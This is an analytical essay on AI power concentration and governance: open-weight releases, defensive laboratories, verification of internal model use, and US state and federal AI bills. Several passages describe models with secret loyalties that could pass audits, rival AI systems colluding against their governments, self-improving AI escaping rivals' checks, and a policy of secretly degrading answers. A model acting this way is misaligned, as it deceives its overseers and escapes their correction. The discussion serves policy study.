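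Delangue wants governments to regulate the use of AI, not the weights. He compares weights to steel, models offered through a company's servers to engines, and finished applications to cars. He argues that nobody regulates steel to make driving safe, because regulators can crash-test the cars. This approach works for a hiring tool, whose maker has to obey employment law whichever model it uses, but not for a ransomware gang that downloads the weights and builds its own attack tool, because that tool has no law-abiding maker to regulate.

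Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI was not among the first signatories but signed later. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia gains when many customers train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. OpenAI's support also has limits. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that the company released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its strongest ones closed.

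The letter is right that a downloaded model keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt or obeys an order to stop serving customers, but users still depend on the developer for the next version. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta itself had stopped releasing open models and was only now resuming, with a model called Muse Glimmer and a version of Muse Spark 1.2 to follow. During such a break, users keep their current model, while attackers may get a better one elsewhere.

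David Wroe's *Balance of terror*, published by Open Forum in reply to Zuckerberg, focuses on deliberate misuse. Many programmers reading open-source software can find accidental bugs, but they can't stop a criminal from downloading a model, removing its safeguards and training it to attack. Wroe also doubts that a balance would be stable, because strategists struggled to keep the peace between two nuclear powers and Zuckerberg's plan would have 8.3 billion players. Even if defenders eventually came out ahead, a period of devastating attacks might come first.

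The length of that period depends on the slowest defenders. Suppose a million small organisations receive a free model that can repair their systems, and 95 percent use it properly within a month. The other 50,000 are in more danger than before, because attackers can use the same model to find them easily. Zuckerberg's near-term plan partly reflects this problem. He wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets the finished model. This would give defenders a head start, though he wants it to delay releases as little as possible.

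Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology. He wants developers to keep reducing biological risks in their models and governments to control dangerous materials, and he would change course if harmful cases began to appear. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to such cases by blocking dangerous requests, but after an open release it can only improve the next model. The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Waiting for evidence of harm is therefore a poor policy for open weights, though it is reasonable when the developer controls access.

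Openness helps against some kinds of abuse, because outside researchers can search the model's inner workings for hidden aims and the company can't monitor what users do with it. But the company can still keep a better model for itself. Meta's new safeguard is a board with the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each release meets them. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the board, and the criteria cover releases, not Meta's internal use of its models.

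### A research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of misuse seriously and doesn't want openness at any cost. He proposes a research commons in which governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for large amounts of computing power. Researchers from many institutions could use it, along with leading models, without joining a big developer. He compares this with the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open when telecommunications companies had good reason to want a closed system.

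One of his examples shows how a holder can withdraw help without the user noticing. Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly make some of its model's answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing system. A researcher who received those answers might have concluded that the model was bad at the task or that the research idea was bad. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

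Konwinski admits a commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest developers. He hopes having less money would push researchers towards designs the big laboratories overlook, and that variety could reduce the faults that models share. A commons would be less help to a hospital that had lost access to a leading model, because it could offer only a weaker replacement.

The commons might be most useful as a source of experts who understand advanced AI and don't work for a holder. Governments currently have too few such experts to check what developers claim. The essay doesn't settle who would decide what the commons publishes, though. If the commons released a model with dangerous capabilities, the result would be the same as with any other open release.

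### A network of defensive laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in different democracies in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. The laboratories' only mission would be to build AI that can defend people against *rogue AI*, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person gave them those goals. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, and the rules would forbid the laboratories from using their AI for military or economic dominance.

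The laboratories would share their progress with one another but not with the public. Bengio thinks publishing a defence would help an attacker design a way around it. The laboratories would share within the network so that, if one of them accidentally creates a rogue AI or democracy collapses in its country, the others have AI that is at least as strong.

This arrangement deals well with the withdrawal of protection, and with a leader who ignores the courts, because no single government could command all the laboratories. It protects less well against leaks because the laboratories share their best work, so a thief would need to break into only the least secure one. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the laboratories are following their mission.

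Deciding how much laboratories should share is also difficult, because the network needs them to be equally strong without being alike. If they share all their methods, they will build similar systems with similar weaknesses, but if they share little, one may gradually get far ahead of the others.

Cotra describes what could happen if rival AI systems are too alike. In her scenario, the American and Chinese armed forces both depend on AI systems that were trained in broadly similar ways and turned out to have goals their developers never intended. The two systems might then cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. This shared fault would be especially dangerous because each side was counting on its own system to stop the other's. Platformer similarly criticizes Zuckerberg, who also relies on rival systems to check one another, for treating safety as a question of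 who has AI when people may be unable to control it at all.

Zuckerberg himself describes how a balance among rivals could break down. A self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power, and a laboratory with 1 percent of the world's compute would then match everyone else combined. The simplest protection he suggests is for several laboratories to reach this point at about the same time, though he doesn't claim that their systems would be benevolent.

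Keeping rivals close together gives the leader less time to test its models, even if all goes well. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival can spend ten extra weeks testing a model and still release it first, but one only two weeks ahead would lose its lead. Cotra makes this objection to any plan for keeping several companies level, and also thinks the balance would be hard to engineer. Bengio's laboratories would have less reason to hurry because they wouldn't be competing for customers. But they would still have to keep up with commercial developers, or their defences would soon be too weak.

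### What a verifier would have to inspect

Cotra proposes that AI companies sell outsiders the models they use internally and train models to put the law before the company. Both measures would limit what a few companies can do with their lead. She also wants internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to train in different priorities, and a third party to verify these measures, but she doesn't say what that party would examine.

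To check the rule on sales, the verifier would need a complete list of the company's models and records of how much computing power each of its data centres uses. A large amount of unexplained computing could be a sign that a model is missing from the list. The verifier could then compare digital fingerprints of the weights to confirm that the company's staff and its customers have the same model. Even when the weights match, safeguards can limit the version that customers get, as they do with Claude Fable, so the verifier would also have to compare safeguards, instructions, tools and speed. It would have to check prices too, because a company could offer a model for sale but charge so much, such as a million dollars per question, that almost no one could buy it.

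Even with inspections, the rule would let a company sell the model to everyone and still run a million copies for itself while its largest customer could afford only a thousand. Outsiders would know what the model can do, which would help them prepare, but the company would keep most of the power.

The rule also conflicts with keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers. If staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are right that their strongest models are too dangerous to release, the companies would have to release them anyway or stop using them. Stopping might be better, because it would remove both the company's private advantage and the danger of an accident. But a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is safe, so the rule would have to distinguish testing from other uses. A workable version might let the company sell dangerous models only to vetted customers, provided that someone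 outside the company does the vetting so the company can't comply by approving only its friends.

It is harder to verify that a model will obey the law, because the evidence is in how it was trained. A verifier would have to read the company's training instructions and examples and see who approved each change. It would also need to test the model with illegal orders from the company's leaders. A model with a secret loyalty might pass those tests, so the verifier would have to examine its inner workings too.

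Spot checks of training runs wouldn't be enough. If a company does 1,000 training runs a year and the verifier examines 50 at random, the verifier has a 5 percent chance of picking the one run that inserted a secret loyalty. The verifier would do better with automatic records of every run that nobody at the company can delete, and a rule that at least two people must approve each run. It would also have to confirm that the model it examined is the one in use, and repeat the checks for each new model.

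As a practical start, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that developers write a report whenever they begin using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in it why this is safe. They would disclose signs of a threat from insiders confidentially to regulators, since publishing them could show a disloyal employee what to avoid. If the insider is the chief executive, someone else would have to write that part.

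A law-abiding model also gives little protection against a government that rewrites the law or controls how the model interprets it, and the company would have given up its own power to refuse.

### State laws

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law is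 the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Most of these duties concern customers who misuse a model and models that escape control. For example, a framework might describe how a developer tests whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon. An auditor who checks whether the developer follows its own framework will look for abuse by executives only if the framework mentions it.

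Whistleblower protection is the most useful provision against a dishonest holder. A chief executive who wants to misuse a model usually needs engineers to help, and engineers are more likely to report such an order if they can do it without losing their jobs. The protection becomes less useful as AI replaces the engineers.

The definition of harm leaves another gap because it omits political harm. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's definition is nearly identical. Both cover a model's use by its developer as well as by customers. But an executive who used a model to spy on judges, or gave it a secret loyalty that nobody had yet activated, would injure no one and might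 destroy no property.

### Bills before Congress

In December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version would have required developers above a certain size to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers but would require developers to get approval before releasing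 an advanced model. On its own, that requirement wouldn't cover a company's best model if the company kept it internal.

The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring it. Jacobs's office says the bill would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had asked the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies use them internally.

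Of the provisions in these bills, tests before internal use most directly address a holder that keeps a powerful model for itself. The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. This is meant to keep AI from improving itself out of control, but it could also help here because people overseeing the training might notice an attempt to insert a secret loyalty. The bill's liability rule covers unintended actions by a model that harm third parties, so it would add no liability for an executive whose model did what the executive intended.

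Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the best public models in hacking, criminals could by then have had open-weight models as capable as today's best for almost a year. The emergency power would take effect much sooner, but it couldn't be used to recall weights already published.

All three bills would give more power to an administration that has already used export controls to withdraw two models. As Hashim and colleagues point out, the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the current informal approval system into law. This could be an improvement if it brought published criteria and appeals, which developers now lack. But the commerce secretary works for the president, and neither evaluators inside the companies nor tests before release would stop a president from misusing a model the government already has.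 Bengio warned in 2023 that licensing, like restrictions on open release, could leave dangerous power with the few laboratories allowed to do the work. The bills leave state laws in place, which is a modest safeguard because a state could keep requiring reports if the federal regulator stopped requiring them.

Holders also try to influence the rules that will apply to them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Independent experts are also scarce. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

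A White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that finds too many problems may lose the contract the following year, so audits would be more reliable if a regulator assigned the auditors and the companies only paid them.

### Publishing defences and restricting attack tools

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for *defensive acceleration*, which means developing technologies that favour defence faster than those that favour attack. He preferred defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, such as air filters against disease, software with mathematical proofs of its security, and crowd-written notes on social media. In a follow-up in January 2025, he accepted that defensive acceleration might be too slow if superintelligence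 came soon. He suggested holding AI users and developers liable for harm and, as a last resort, building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Because this would create a very powerful central switch, he wanted several international bodies to share control of it.

Publishing a defence is clearly a good idea when it can't be used to attack and still works after attackers have studied it. Safer programming languages meet both conditions. Many serious flaws arise when a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory, and some languages prevent nearly all such mistakes. Google reported in 2024 that these flaws had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent, after it began writing more of its new code in such languages. Switching languages takes years, however, and the old code stays in use.

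Published fixes for software flaws mostly help defenders, but they are safe only for users who install them before attackers can study them. Tools that find flaws help both attackers and defenders, though their owners can withhold the part that builds working attacks, as Anthropic partly does.

Air filters and masks protect people from an epidemic but can't be used to start one. Biological knowledge is harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts, because a model that helps design a vaccine may also be able to help make a virus more dangerous. It therefore makes sense to distribute protective equipment widely while restricting the model's riskiest capabilities and the materials needed to make a weapon.

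Defenses against fraud and disinformation also vary in how safely they can be made public. A bank can safely announce that it calls customers back before large transfers, but a criminal with a copy of a filter can keep rewriting a message until it gets through. Drone defenses are mixed too, since a net over a building is purely defensive but an interceptor drone can hit other targets.

Detecting secret loyalties may be the hardest case. A developer who knows exactly how auditors will search could train a model to pass, which supports Bengio's preference for secrecy. But if auditors keep all their methods secret, the public can't judge whether the search was good enough.

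Where defences spread, they also protect people from the AI's holder. A company can't use its model to exploit a flaw that its customers have already repaired, although the repair could introduce a new one.

Someone has to pay for this work and decide what to repair first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source groups, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Those are small amounts for software that runs much of the internet. Anthropic also suggested an independent body as a future home for such projects. That body could collect money from many companies and governments, pay maintainers, and choose which systems to protect first. It could also publish the figures that critics have asked for.

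Such a body would still need access to a leading model, which Anthropic or the US government could cut off. A contract might protect it from the company but not from an export order, so it would be safer using models from several countries. Its records would be another weak point. At the start of November, maintainers had not fixed 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anyone who stole the list would have thousands of possible flaws to try. The body would do better to hold each report only as long as necessary and to keep intelligence agencies out of its management.

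### The proposals compared

The table gives the likely effect of each proposal compared with late 2026, when a few companies decided who could use their best models and the US government could overrule them.

| Proposal | Leaks | Withdrawal of protection | Shared faults | Abuse by the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Much worse: attackers get the model at once | Solved for the released version, not the next | Easier to find, but every user of the model has them | Users can inspect the model, but the company may keep a better one |
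| Research commons | Depends on what it publishes | Offers a weaker replacement | Better if its designs differ | Supplies independent experts |
| Network of laboratories | Worse: more places to steal from | Better: the others can take over | Worse if the laboratories share their methods | Better: no single government commands them all |
| Selling internal models | Worse, unless somebody vets the buyers | Better against hoarding, but the company can still cut off a customer | Little effect | Ends exclusive access, but not the advantage in computing power |
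| Models that put the law first | Little effect | Little effect | Worse if all models misread the law in the same way | Better against executives, little help against a lawless government |
| State laws | Slightly better, through published security plans | Little effect | Incident reports may reveal some | Whistleblowers help, but the definition of harm misses political abuse |
| Federal bills | Better for new models | Possibly worse: the government can block more easily | Better if evaluators use their own methods | Better against companies, especially with tests before internal use |
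| Publishing defences | Little risk, except when a repair reveals a flaw | Better: repairs last | Better with safer code, worse if everyone copies the same faulty repair | Better: fewer flaws to exploit |
| Independent body | Its list of unrepaired flaws is a target | Better with several suppliers | Better with several models | Better: the holder no longer decides alone whom to protect |
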